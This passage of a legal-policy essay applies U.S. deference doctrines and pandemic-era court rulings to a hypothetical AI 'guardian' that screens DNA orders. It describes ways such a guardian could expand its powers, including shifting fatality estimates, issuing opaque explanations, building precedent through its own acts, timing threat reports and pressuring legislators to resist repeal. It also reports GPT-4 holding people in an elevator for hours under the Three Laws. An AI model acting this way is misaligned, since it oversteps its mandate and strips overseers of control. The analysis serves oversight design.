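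In the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), Justice Scalia wrote for five justices that *Chevron* applied to an agency's reading of its own jurisdiction as it did to any other question. He called the line between "jurisdictional" questions and ordinary ones a mirage. Suppose one statute gives an agency "jurisdiction" to stop telecommunications carriers from imposing unreasonable conditions, and another bans such conditions and lets the agency make rules to carry out the ban. Under either statute, people will argue about whether the agency may cap the price of internet service, and Scalia saw no reason for a court to defer under one and not the other.

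Scalia added that the Court had deferred even on express limits. Congress had once forbidden the EPA to "modify" certain requirements for toxic pollutants, and the Court accepted the agency's view that it could still grant exceptions to them. Critics objected that such deference let agencies judge the limits of their own power. Scalia answered that courts should enforce every statutory limit rigorously and let an agency go no further than an ambiguity fairly allows.

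Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting with two colleagues, thought a court must first decide for itself whether Congress gave the agency power to interpret the disputed provision. He wrote that an agency "cannot exercise interpretive authority until it has it". Scalia objected that judges would then have to work out what Congress wanted for each provision, with no standard to guide them.

Scalia was probably right that questions about how much power an agency has can't be separated from questions about how it uses that power. Whether an order is "dangerous" under the sample mandate is a question of both kinds. But that is as good a reason to defer on neither as to defer on both. His remedy also works best where the limits are clear, and the pollution case suggests that even a prohibition can be ambiguous. If the drafters forbade the guardian to read private communications, it could reasonably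 argue that a list of whom a biologist had written to, and when, is not a communication.

### *Loper Bright* and the best reading

Eleven years later Roberts wrote the opinion in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron*. Congress had let the National Marine Fisheries Service require fishing boats to carry observers who collect data, and had named three groups of vessels that had to pay for them. The agency made Atlantic herring boats pay as well, though they were in none of the groups. Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts, not agencies, to decide questions of law. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that, under the ruling, a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and judges must find it themselves.

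Agencies keep some influence over how courts read unclear statutes. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), an overtime pay case, a court gives more weight to an agency's reading when it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent with the agency's earlier statements. Such a reading has the "power to persuade" but doesn't bind the court.

Congress can also grant an agency discretion by expressly letting it define a term, telling it to fill in the details of a program, or using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The best reading of the statute is then that the agency has a choice, and the court decides only the limits of that discretion and whether the agency acted reasonably within them.

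A drafter could therefore restore most of *Chevron* deference with a few words. The sample mandate lets the guardian "block dangerous ones", which leaves a reviewer free to decide what "dangerous" means. If it said "block any that the system considers dangerous", the guardian would decide, and the reviewer could object only in extreme cases. The longer phrase looks harmless, and a drafter might well add it to avoid arguments over individual orders.

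### How much deference mattered

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) covers 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes, all reviewed by federal appeals courts between 2003 and 2013 in opinions citing *Chevron*. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) is a similar study of 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*.

| Study | How the court treated the agency's reading | Agency won |
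|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Walker | Applied *Chevron* | 77.4% |
| Barnett and Walker | Applied *Skidmore* | 56.0% |
| Barnett and Walker | Decided afresh, with no deference | 38.5% |
| Goodwin and Holm | All cases | 57% (52 of 91) |
| Goodwin and Holm | Found that Congress had granted discretion | 89% (16 of 18) |
| Goodwin and Holm | Found the statute unambiguous | 21% (4 of 19) |
| Goodwin and Holm | Looked for the best reading of an ambiguous statute, with no grant of discretion | 55% (27 of 49) |

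Without *Chevron*, agencies in the older study won 53.6% of the time overall, about 24 points less than with it. Almost all of their success under *Chevron* came at step two. Courts stopped at step one in 30% of the cases and agencies won 39.0% of those. In the other 70%, agencies won 93.8%:

$$0.30 \times 0.390 + 0.70 \times 0.938 \approx 0.77.$$

The agency hardly ever lost once a judge had called the statute ambiguous. But a judge who already liked the agency's reading had a reason to call the statute ambiguous, so part of the 24-point gap may come from judges choosing the doctrine that suited their conclusion.

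Comparing whole eras avoids this problem. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to sort about 500,000 published Supreme Court and appeals court decisions and identify which cases agencies won. Agencies won 58% of their appeals court cases on average between 1920 and 2020, and they did not consistently win more when the law became more deferential, even after *Chevron*. Stiglitz suggests that judges are too busy to work through most technical cases from scratch, so they usually side with the agency whatever the doctrine. When they care about a case, the doctrine is flexible enough to let them rule against the agency.

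Deference can have an effect that win rates don't show, though. If agencies respond to it by adopting bolder readings of statutes, they may gain power without winning more often. Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?* describes a survey of 128 officials who draft agency rules. The officials indicated that their agencies interpret statutes somewhat more aggressively when they expect a court to apply *Chevron*. Stiglitz's theoretical model implies that bolder readings would offset only part of the benefit, so deference should still raise win rates somewhat, but Stiglitz concedes that doubts remain. For a guardian, the boldness matters more than the win rate, because most of its actions would never come before a reviewer.

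Evidence since 2024 is mixed on whether agencies win less often without *Chevron*. Goodwin and Holm contrast their 57% win rate with the 70% or more that agencies won under *Chevron*, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) welcomes the fall as the intended result of *Loper Bright*. But *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies*, a study of 173 federal cases, found that agencies' win rate rose by 8.5% after the decision. Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer said in January that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. These samples are small and contain different mixes of agencies. The 57% is also almost exactly Stiglitz's average for the past century, so it is hard to call the new regime unusually harsh.

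In Goodwin and Holm's sample, agencies won 16 of 18 cases when the court found a grant of discretion, which is close to their old record at *Chevron* step two. They did no better when the court weighed any of the *Skidmore* factors, whether or not it named the case (8 wins in 15 cases). If this pattern lasts, a delegate will do best in court when the drafter of its mandate has left the matter to the delegate's judgment.

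### Deference on facts

*Loper Bright* concerns questions of law, such as what "threat" means in a statute. Whether a threat exists is a question of fact, and courts still leave most of those to agencies. Courts ask whether an agency's finding is "arbitrary and capricious". The agency must examine the relevant data and rationally explain how the facts support its decision, but judges may not substitute their own view. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are sometimes especially deferential about scientific or technical predictions.

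A year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court showed how much room this leaves. A federal board had approved a railway from Utah's oil-rich Uinta Basin after preparing the statement of environmental effects that the National Environmental Policy Act requires. An appeals court faulted the board for not studying how the railway would affect oil drilling at one end and refining at the other. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that agencies deserve "substantial deference" about the scope and content of these statements, as Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reports.

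Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, sees a conflict here between two of the Court's habits, and comments drily that sweeping deference has "all of a sudden" become a bedrock principle. The conflict is smaller than it looks if judges decide what the Act requires and agencies decide how much detail a useful study needs. The Act also requires agencies only to study harm, not to avoid causing it, so a mistake about the scope of a study matters less than a mistake about whom to stop.

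An agency's power to find facts includes the power to decide what counts as good evidence. Makers of flavored e-cigarettes complained that the FDA had rejected their products for lacking a comparison with tobacco-flavored ones, which its guidance had never explicitly requested. In *FDA v. Wages & White Lion* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the requirement followed predictably from the guidance, and that the agency could work out its standard while deciding applications. The companies also pointed to internal FDA memoranda that seemed to show a different test. The FDA said the memoranda had played no part in its decisions, and the Court would not question that statement without a strong showing of bad faith.

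The 2026 tariff case involved a finding with much larger consequences, because the president's powers under the emergency statute begin when he declares an unusual and extraordinary threat. According to the opinion in *2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026), the government argued that no court could review that declaration. The justices decided what "regulate" means but did not rule on the declared emergencies. A delegate can therefore still decide whether a threat exists, even when it cannot decide what "threat" means.

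### Who decides that a pathogen could kill a million people?

The guardian in the sample mandate may act only to prevent the release of "engineered pathogens able to kill more than a million people". Suppose a laboratory orders the genetic material of a modified virus, and the guardian blocks the order. The laboratory objects that the virus is far less deadly than that.

One rough way to estimate the deaths is

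$$D = N \times a \times f,$$

where $N$ is the world's population, $a$ the share of people the virus would infect, and $f$ the share of those infected who would die. Take eight billion people and an infection rate of 1%. The evidence is thin, and competent virologists put the fatality rate anywhere from 0.5% to 3%, with 1% as the best guess. The best guess gives 800,000 deaths, which is below the line, and the top of the range gives 2.4 million.

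Evidence alone cannot settle whether the virus is "able to" kill a million people, because the answer depends on whether the mandate means the best guess or the worst plausible case. Under *Chevron* the guardian could have chosen either reading, but under *Loper Bright* the reviewer chooses. The reviewer might well choose the worst case, since a car is able to reach 150 miles an hour even if it rarely does, so the best reading isn't always a narrow one. The reviewer would also have to decide whether the estimate should assume that people have vaccines, and whether one altered gene makes a natural virus "engineered".

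Suppose the reviewer decides that the best guess is what matters. Without reinterpreting any word of its mandate, the guardian looks at the same data again and revises its best guess of the fatality rate to 1.5%. The estimate becomes 1.2 million deaths, and the block is lawful. A court that asked only whether the finding was reasonable would have to accept it, because 1.5% is well within the range that experts defend. To prevent this, the drafters could require the guardian to commit to a method of estimation before it sees an order, or assign the estimate to a separate body that has no power to block orders.

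### Is expertise a reason to defer?

Justice Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* argues for deferring to the expert agency. The FDA, for example, regulates proteins and must sometimes decide whether an "alpha amino acid polymer" is one. Kagan doubted that many judges would feel confident deciding that, or even know what such a polymer is. Agencies also learn from running a program for years. And many ambiguities call for a choice of policy, such as how much aircraft noise is compatible with restoring "natural quiet" to the Grand Canyon. She would leave those choices to agencies because they answer to a president whom people can vote out.

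The arguments from knowledge and experience are even stronger for a guardian that has screened millions of DNA orders. A reviewer who overruled it on how a mutation affects the spread of a virus would usually be wrong, and the mistake could be catastrophic. The argument from accountability doesn't apply, because nobody elects a guardian. A guardian also can't work out from biology how much delay to vaccine research people should accept, just as an official can't work out from acoustics how quiet a canyon should be.

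The government had also argued that some statutes are too technical for judges to interpret without *Chevron*. Gorsuch replied that judges handled such statutes before 1984, and that the Supreme Court had managed without *Chevron* for eight years. This is a good answer for human agencies, because judges in those cases heard from experts on both sides and could follow the dispute well enough to decide it. But if a guardian understood viruses better than any human, a laboratory might find no expert able to contradict it, and would perhaps need an AI of its own.

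But the same gap in knowledge is also a reason to be wary of deference. During the deliberations over *Chevron*, Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes this as a symptom of the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need expertise to deal with complex technology, but the more expert they become, the less courts, legislators and the public can understand or control them. A reviewer with Stevens's habit would defer most on the questions it understands least, so a guardian could widen its powers by giving explanations that nobody can follow.

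*Skidmore* is a poor safeguard here. Thorough reasoning is some evidence of care when it takes a human agency months, but an AI could produce a thorough, consistent argument for either reading of its mandate in minutes. A very capable system might interpret legal texts better than most judges, but it would still be ruling on the extent of its own power, so the case for deferring to it on the mandate's meaning is weak. The case is much stronger on questions of biology, provided that someone has checked how often the guardian is right.

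### Deference to audit

Caputo proposes a way to do that checking for human agencies that use AI tools. Federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 such uses. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each system, recording its purpose, its versions, and how the agency evaluates and monitors it. Under "deference to audit", a court would defer after verifying that the agency had audited its use of AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than because the agency is expert. One evaluation can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

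This fits factual findings much better than legal ones. Auditors could give the guardian sequences from known viruses and check how well it predicts their spread and fatality. No such test can show whether "able to" refers to the best guess or the worst case. Auditors also don't have many examples of engineered pathogens that killed a million people, so they would have to extrapolate from milder ones. And a good test result means little if the system behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

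The choice of standard matters as well. Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, ten of them truly dangerous, and an audit finds that the guardian classifies 99.9% of both dangerous and harmless orders correctly. It would almost certainly catch nearly all of the ten, but it would also block about 1,000 harmless orders. The share of its blocks that were justified would be roughly

$$\frac{10}{10 + 1{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

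A court that deferred because the guardian had passed its audit would be wrong about 99 of every 100 laboratories that complained. The auditors would have to report how often blocks are justified, and the court would still have to review the individual order.

Caputo would also make agencies go through a fresh procedure whenever an update to a model effectively amends the rule it applies. If a retrained guardian put the fatality rate of a family of viruses at 1.5% instead of 1%, it would start blocking orders it used to allow, even though the wording of its mandate had not changed. Caputo's rule would let the overseers examine the new estimate before any laboratory lost an order because of it.

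## How courts have read mandates to deal with disease and other emergencies

If a guardian raised its estimate of how deadly a virus is, it would be claiming more power on the grounds that the danger had grown. American health agencies made similar claims during the COVID-19 pandemic, and one of them relied on a law structured much like the sample mandate.

### The eviction moratorium

In March 2020 Congress passed a 120-day ban on evictions from rental homes with certain kinds of federal support. The ban ended in July and Congress didn't renew it. In September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed its own ban, which protected tenants anywhere in the country who declared financial need. Landlords who broke it faced criminal penalties.

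The CDC relied on two sentences in a law from 1944. The first authorizes regulations that the agency judges necessary to stop communicable diseases from spreading between states. Under the second, the agency may carry out those regulations by inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or articles, "and other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". ("His" refers to the surgeon general, who originally held the power.)

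In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court found it difficult to imagine the landlords losing their challenge to the eviction ban. They read the law's two sentences together and took the list in the second to show what kinds of measure the first allows. Everything on the list identifies, isolates or destroys the disease itself. The eviction ban worked much less directly, since only some evicted tenants would move to another state, and only some of those would be infected when they moved. Earlier regulations under the law had mostly quarantined infected people or banned the sale of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles with salmonella.

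The majority also noted that the government had identified no limit on its reading except that the CDC must consider a measure necessary. It asked whether the CDC could then order free grocery delivery for the sick, or free high-speed internet so that people could work from home. The majority added that even if the text were ambiguous, Congress would have to grant a power this large in clear words. To show how large it was, the majority cited the 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction and the nearly $50 billion Congress had provided in rental aid.

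A more direct measure may save fewer lives. The CDC cited studies that traced more than 433,000 cases and 10,000 deaths to the lifting of state eviction bans, and the majority did not dispute those figures. A ban on small turtles presumably saves far fewer people, but the CDC is allowed to impose it because the turtles carry disease. An expected-utility maximizer would rank an eviction ban above the turtle ban.

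Justice Breyer, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, thought the first sentence already gave the CDC power to take any measure essential to containing an outbreak. He read the second sentence as extending that power to personal property, or perhaps just emphasizing some means of enforcement. As historical evidence, he cited a key drafter, who had told a congressional hearing that the second sentence was there to expressly authorize inspections and other steps needed to enforce a quarantine. He also noted that in 1920 health officials had forbidden landlords to remove influenza patients without permission. Finally, he said that quarantine, which the law clearly allows, is arguably more restrictive than a limit on evictions.

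Breyer's reading gives the words "other measures" a natural meaning, and the majority never explained what those words add. But he didn't answer the question about groceries. If the only limit on a power is the delegate's own judgment of what is necessary, that limit will rarely constrain a delegate convinced of its mission.

The sample mandate is somewhat narrower than the 1944 law. Its first sentence gives an instruction without expressly authorizing anything, and its second lacks the phrase "other measures". Act (c), halting AI research, would fail under the majority's approach, because the chain from research to disaster is even longer than the one from eviction to infection. The research would have to improve a tool, and someone would then have to misuse the tool to design a pathogen, obtain the DNA, build the organism and release it. Breyer's approach would help the guardian more, but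 he would have less text to rely on unless the drafters had added "and other measures as necessary" as a precaution.

### How long the ban lasted

The CDC first set its ban to expire on December 31, 2020. Congress extended it by a month, and the CDC then extended it three more times, to the end of July 2021. In May a federal district court held that the CDC had no power to impose the ban, but the judge suspended the ruling while the government appealed.

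The landlords asked the Supreme Court to lift that suspension, and four justices would have done so. Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the ban was unlawful but voted to leave it in place, because the CDC planned to end it within a few weeks and officials could use the time to distribute rental aid. The ban expired on July 31. Three days later the CDC imposed another, limited to counties with substantial or high spread of the virus. The majority considered it practically the same ban, while Breyer called it much more tailored. By late August more than 90% of counties met its criteria.

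The Court ended the CDC's eviction ban on August 26, almost a year after the first version took effect and 16 weeks after the district court's ruling. Landlords had no guarantee of recovering the rent they had lost. The deciding justice had earlier let the ban stand, though he thought it unlawful, because it was due to expire soon. An AI guardian could exploit the same patience by always saying that its boldest measures were about to end.

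### Two vaccine rules on one day

On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court ruled on two vaccine requirements. One came from OSHA, the workplace safety agency in the Benzene case. The other came from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs the federal health insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid.

| | OSHA's rule | HHS's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Employers with at least 100 workers | Hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities in Medicare or Medicaid |
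| Workers affected | About 84 million | About 10 million |
| Testing allowed instead of vaccination | Yes, weekly and with masks | No |
| People the statute protects | Workers | Patients |
| Result | Blocked, 6–3 | Allowed, 5–4 |

OSHA's rule demanded less of each worker, so severity doesn't explain the results. The majority relied on the difference between the agencies' fields. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, the Court held in *NFIB v. OSHA* that OSHA's statute did not "plainly authorize" the rule. Congress had empowered the agency to set workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures. People catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at ball games, so the majority saw it as a general risk of life. The majority would have accepted rules for workers in special danger, such as those in laboratories that study the virus.

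The dissenters thought OSHA's officials were "well within the scope of their authority", as quoted by Law & Crime, a legal news site. They pointed out that OSHA also regulates fire hazards, even though fires break out in homes and schools too. The majority answered that a vaccination, unlike a fire precaution at work, stays with the worker after the shift ends. This difference is real, but it concerns the remedy, whereas the majority's main argument was about the danger.

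HHS's power fit the problem better. Its statute lets it set conditions it finds necessary for patients' health and safety. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that keeping staff from infecting patients with a dangerous virus falls easily within those words. HHS had long required facilities to run infection control programs, and Missouri's lawyer conceded that HHS could make hospital staff wear gloves and wash their hands. The vaccine rule went further than HHS's earlier rules, but the majority noted that HHS had never faced an infection problem on this scale.

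Justice Thomas, dissenting, made the kind of argument that had defeated the eviction ban. The statute's definition of a hospital lists requirements such as having bylaws, keeping clinical records and providing nursing around the clock, and ends with the words about health and safety. Thomas would have limited those general words to similar administrative requirements. The majority answered that HHS's past regulations had covered much more than administration. Thomas replied that an agency's regulations are poor evidence of what Congress allowed it to do.

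His reply matters for a guardian, which might perform thousands of small acts before anyone challenged one. If past practice shows how far a mandate goes, the guardian could widen its mandate simply by acting. HHS's practice was better evidence than such acts would be, because its conditions had been public for years and Missouri did not contest them. A reviewer could give weight to a guardian's practice only if its overseers had known about it and deliberately accepted it.

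Four justices would have blocked both rules and three would have allowed both. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in both majorities, so the distinction between the cases depends on their two votes.

Krishnakumar (2024), in *What the New Major Questions Doctrine Is Not*, cites the two decisions as evidence that justices cannot agree on what counts as major. The majority in the OSHA case had little doubt that the rule was of vast significance. In the health-worker case, the majority didn't mention the major questions doctrine at all, although Thomas thought a rule for 10 million workers was plainly significant. Krishnakumar also criticizes how the justices determined each agency's field. Good purposivists, Krishnakumar argues, look in a statute's preamble, its drafting history or the newspapers of the time for evidence of the problem Congress set out to solve. In the recent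 cases, the majority relied on its own intuitions and on bills that later Congresses had failed to pass.

In the eviction case, Breyer cited a drafter's testimony and a newspaper report from 1920. This evidence is much closer to what Krishnakumar asks for, and it supported the broader reading. Closer attention to purpose therefore won't always keep a mandate narrow. The drafters of the sample mandate could help later readers by recording both what worried them and what they meant to leave out.

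### The World Health Organization and nuclear weapons

In 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, whether a state would break international law by using nuclear weapons in war, given their effects on health and the environment. The WHO is one of the United Nations' specialized agencies, which may ask the court only about legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. The court refused to answer, by a vote of eleven to three according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), a summary of the case.

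The WHO argued that no health service could do much for the victims of even a single nuclear weapon, so the only real treatment was prevention, and prevention required clarity about the law. A guardian might well argue the same way. The WHO's constitution sets it the objective of the highest possible level of health for all peoples, and gives it the very broad power to take "all necessary action" to attain it.

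The majority in the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures in advance to protect people if someone used them. But those effects would be the same whether or not the use was lawful, so the WHO did not need to know if it was. The WHO could work on prevention only through the functions in its constitution. The judges also applied the "principle of speciality", under which an international organization, unlike a state with its general powers, has only the powers its founders gave it and implied powers essential to its duties. An agency that could take up anything that might affect its objectives would hardly be specialized, and other parts of the UN deal with war and disarmament.

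The point about effects is weaker than it looks, because a ruling that nuclear weapons are unlawful might make governments less willing to use them, and legality would then matter a great deal to prevention. The division of labor is a better reason, but only if another body can do what the specialized one may not. That was true here. On the same day, the court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which has a much wider mandate, so the limit on the WHO did very little harm.

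A guardian's limits might be easier to accept if the drafters gave another institution the power to pause dangerous AI research. The guardian could then no longer argue that it must pause the research because nobody else can.

The WHO's supporters also pointed out that its assembly had properly voted to ask the question. The judges replied that following the correct procedure does not make an act valid if it is outside an organization's powers. Each body must first decide the limits of its own jurisdiction, but a court later reviewing the matter can disagree, as this one did.

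### Does the law stretch in an emergency?

In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, Vermeule (2009) argues that legal limits on the executive give way in emergencies and that lawyers can't realistically prevent this. The title refers to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and later a Nazi, who thought that no legislator could foresee what an emergency would require, so someone had to be able to act outside the ordinary rules. Vermeule describes "black holes" in American administrative law, where statutes or judges exempt the executive from legal constraint, and "grey holes", where the constraint survives mostly in appearance. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, a reply to Vermeule, explains that grey holes come from flexible standards like "reasonableness" and "good cause", which judges keep citing in a crisis while demanding much less from the government.

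If Vermeule is right, the limits on a guardian would be weakest when it was most inclined to exceed them. The pandemic cases give his argument mixed support.

The COVID-19 rulings mostly suggest that an emergency does not lead courts to read agencies' powers more broadly. The Supreme Court ended the CDC's eviction ban while the United States was recording about 150,000 new infections a day, and it blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule during an even larger wave. LeClercq (2022) observes in *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* that scholars and policymakers had assumed judges would defer to expert agencies in a national emergency, and that the OSHA ruling contradicted that assumption.

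Vermeule's account fits better on procedure. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect, but they may skip this step for "good cause". HHS skipped it for the health-worker rule because it believed delay would endanger patients. Justice Alito objected that vaccines had been widely available for ten months when HHS issued the rule, and that the president had announced it nearly two months earlier. The majority accepted the government's explanation. But this is only one case, and a writer at Law & Liberty who took a quick look at how agencies use the good-cause exemption found results quite at odds with Vermeule's account, though the writer was careful not to call this research.

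The eviction case also fits a cycle that Vermeule describes in *Holmes on Emergencies*, in which courts first defer to a government's claim of emergency and later reassert themselves. The justices eventually read the CDC's powers narrowly, but by then the ban had been in force for most of the period when it mattered. A correct ruling that comes a year late might do little for someone subject to a guardian's decisions.

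None of these cases tests Vermeule's argument where he thinks it is strongest. *From Executive to Administration* (2008), a blog post about the article, notes that he meant to discuss national security emergencies rather than economic ones or natural disasters, although some of his examples come from environmental rules. An engineered pathogen could be a terrorist's weapon or another country's, so a guardian's worst emergency would be much more like the ones Vermeule had in mind than COVID-19 was. Drafters should therefore be wary of limits that depend on words like "reasonable", because a judge can relax such a standard without admitting it. That is much harder with a list of two powers or a limit of 48 hours.

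### Expiry dates and renewal votes

A legislature can also limit a power with a sunset clause, which ends the power on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it. This shifts the burden of winning a vote from those who want to end the power to those who want to keep it. Congress's own eviction ban worked this way and lapsed on schedule.

American emergency law puts the burden on those who want an emergency to end. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the president decides whether to keep his own emergency powers. The Act requires each house of Congress to consider a vote on ending an emergency every six months, but for more than 40 years Congress almost entirely ignored this duty. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. Congress ended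 the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but only about a month before the president planned to end it himself. By 2025 presidents had declared around 90 emergencies under the Act, and roughly half were still in force.

Powers that need a legislature's vote to continue have a more varied history. Britain's Parliament passed an anti-terrorism law in 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs, and set it to expire after six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until 2000, when it passed a permanent law instead. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate couldn't agree on terms. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had ended by its two-year limit.

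These examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that emergency powers lapse when the public can see the danger has passed. Terrorism never visibly ended, and most of the powers to fight it became permanent.

Judges have occasionally treated a power as lasting only as long as the emergency, rather than until a set date. After the First World War, Congress restricted rents and evictions in Washington, D.C., because of a housing shortage. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1921, partly because it was temporary, in an opinion by Justice Holmes. After Congress had extended the law twice, Holmes wrote in 1924 that a law justified by an emergency can stop operating when the emergency is over, and that courts may examine the facts to decide whether it is. Vermeule discusses this idea as "ex post sunsetting".

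### When the threat is permanent

Holmes's approach would do little for the sample mandate. Nobody can make the world forget how to engineer a pathogen, so no court is likely to find that the emergency is over. A fixed date would still produce a vote, but probably a predictable one. If legislators renew a mandate each year with probability $r$, the chance that it survives $n$ years is

$$r^n.$$

With $r = 0.95$, the mandate has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. A permanent threat might raise $r$ to 0.99, which would raise that chance to about 90%. In practice the years aren't independent, because a power that people have come to rely on gets harder to end.

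Even a near-certain renewal gives legislators a chance to change the terms. They could review how many orders the guardian had blocked, how many of those blocks proved justified, and whether its interpretation of "dangerous" had drifted. They could then narrow the mandate as a condition of renewing it. A president can veto a law that narrows an existing power, but vetoing a narrower renewal is much less attractive because the whole power would then lapse.

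The expiry clause would also change the guardian's incentives around act (d), resisting repeal. A guardian trying to keep its powers would need legislators to vote to renew them, instead of only having to prevent a vote for repeal, so it would have a reason to frighten legislators. It would also know more about the threat than anyone else and could choose when to report it. The drafters could require reports at fixed intervals throughout the year, so that an alarming finding the week before the vote would at least look odd.

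Lapsing by accident is a real danger as well. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten truly dangerous orders arrive each year, and a political dispute delays renewal by three weeks. The expected number of dangerous orders in that gap is

$$10 \times \frac{3}{52} \approx 0.6,$$

and the true number could be higher, because a malicious buyer can read a calendar. A sensible clause would hand screening to the DNA companies or a public agency when the guardian's authority ended. If nobody else could do the job, legislators would have no real choice about renewal, and the expiry date would be mostly for show.

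The drafters should also apply the expiry date to the whole mandate, not only to the second sentence, with its powers to screen and block. If only that sentence expired, the first would remain as an open-ended instruction to prevent the release of pathogens, and the guardian could argue that it must imply some power to do so. Something similar happened in 2020, when Congress let its narrow eviction ban expire and the CDC imposed a broader one under a law that had no expiry date. If the drafters give the guardian any temporary powers, they should forbid it to use one again on the same facts, so that it can't let a measure lapse and reimpose it a few days later.

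## How language models read the scope of a rule

If the drafters forbid a guardian to use a temporary power twice on the same facts, the guardian still has to decide whether the current facts are the same, because every written limit needs an interpreter. A guardian built today would probably be based on a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text, including many judicial opinions. Researchers have begun to measure how such models read rules.

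### Broad and narrow readings

In a training method called constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a model judges which replies comply with them. The developers then use those judgments to train the final system. If the judging model reads a principle broadly, the trained system learns the broad reading, even though nobody chose it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines the judging step.

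Researchers took 56 principles from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and reworded each as a rule about a chatbot's reply. One rule reads, "Your response must minimize existential risks for humanity". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether replies from real chatbot conversations complied with the rules.

Each model judged under three conditions. In one, it received only the rule. In another, corresponding to textualism, the researchers told it to read the rule narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of the words and without guessing at any wider aim. In the third, corresponding to purposivism, they told it to read the rule broadly, to achieve what a reasonable designer would have wanted, even if that meant departing from the literal text.

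He and colleagues then selected the replies on which the narrow and broad instructions produced opposite answers, and checked which answer each model had given without instructions. All five models favored the broad reading overall. On a few rules, such as one against offending non-Western cultural traditions, most models favored the narrow reading. On the rule about existential risks, broad readings entirely dominated.

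"Broad" here describes a method of interpretation, and He and colleagues do not report whether broad readings made the rules stricter or looser. The result is therefore not clearly bad news for narrow mandates, even though no rule on the list is closer to a guardian's mission than this one. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a recipe for lentil soup. On a literal reading, the reply breaks the rule because the recipe does nothing to minimize the risk of human extinction. On a purposive reading, it complies because the designer presumably only wanted to stop the chatbot from making such disasters more likely. Most chatbot conversations are much more like the soup recipe than like a plan for a bioweapon, so the broad reading may often have been the looser one.

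When He and colleagues had one of the Qwen models apply 12 methods of interpretation to each rule, the rule about existential risks also produced more disagreement than any other. Narrow prohibitions, such as the rule against threatening or aggressive replies, produced almost none.

### GPT-4 and the elevator

He and colleagues also describe a 2024 conversation in which they gave Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics to OpenAI's GPT-4. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders that don't conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself when that doesn't conflict with the other two.

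GPT-4 was asked to imagine that it operated an elevator. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a government order to stay indoors. A couple who seemed unaware of this got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 could keep the doors open until they left, take them to the lobby and let them out, take them to the lobby but keep the doors shut, or shut the doors and stay on the same floor.

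It shut the doors and stayed put. It conceded that this might amount to imprisonment, but thought that letting the couple go outside would do more harm. The researchers told it that eight hours had passed and that the couple had spent much of the time yelling for help. It kept the doors closed. After another eight hours one of the passengers was crying, and GPT-4 still kept the doors closed, though it now proposed to alert the building's managers or the emergency services if it could. (He and colleagues write that GPT-4 eventually released the couple, but the transcript they print ends with both still inside.)

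The Three Laws don't give a robot any power to detain people. GPT-4 inferred that power from its duty to prevent harm, based on a rumor, much as the CDC inferred a power over evictions from its job of stopping disease. This is only one conversation with an old model, and none of the four options let it just warn the couple. A current model might well open the doors. But the first sentence of the sample mandate, "Prevent the release of engineered pathogens", could lead a model to make the same inference.

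### Measuring disagreement

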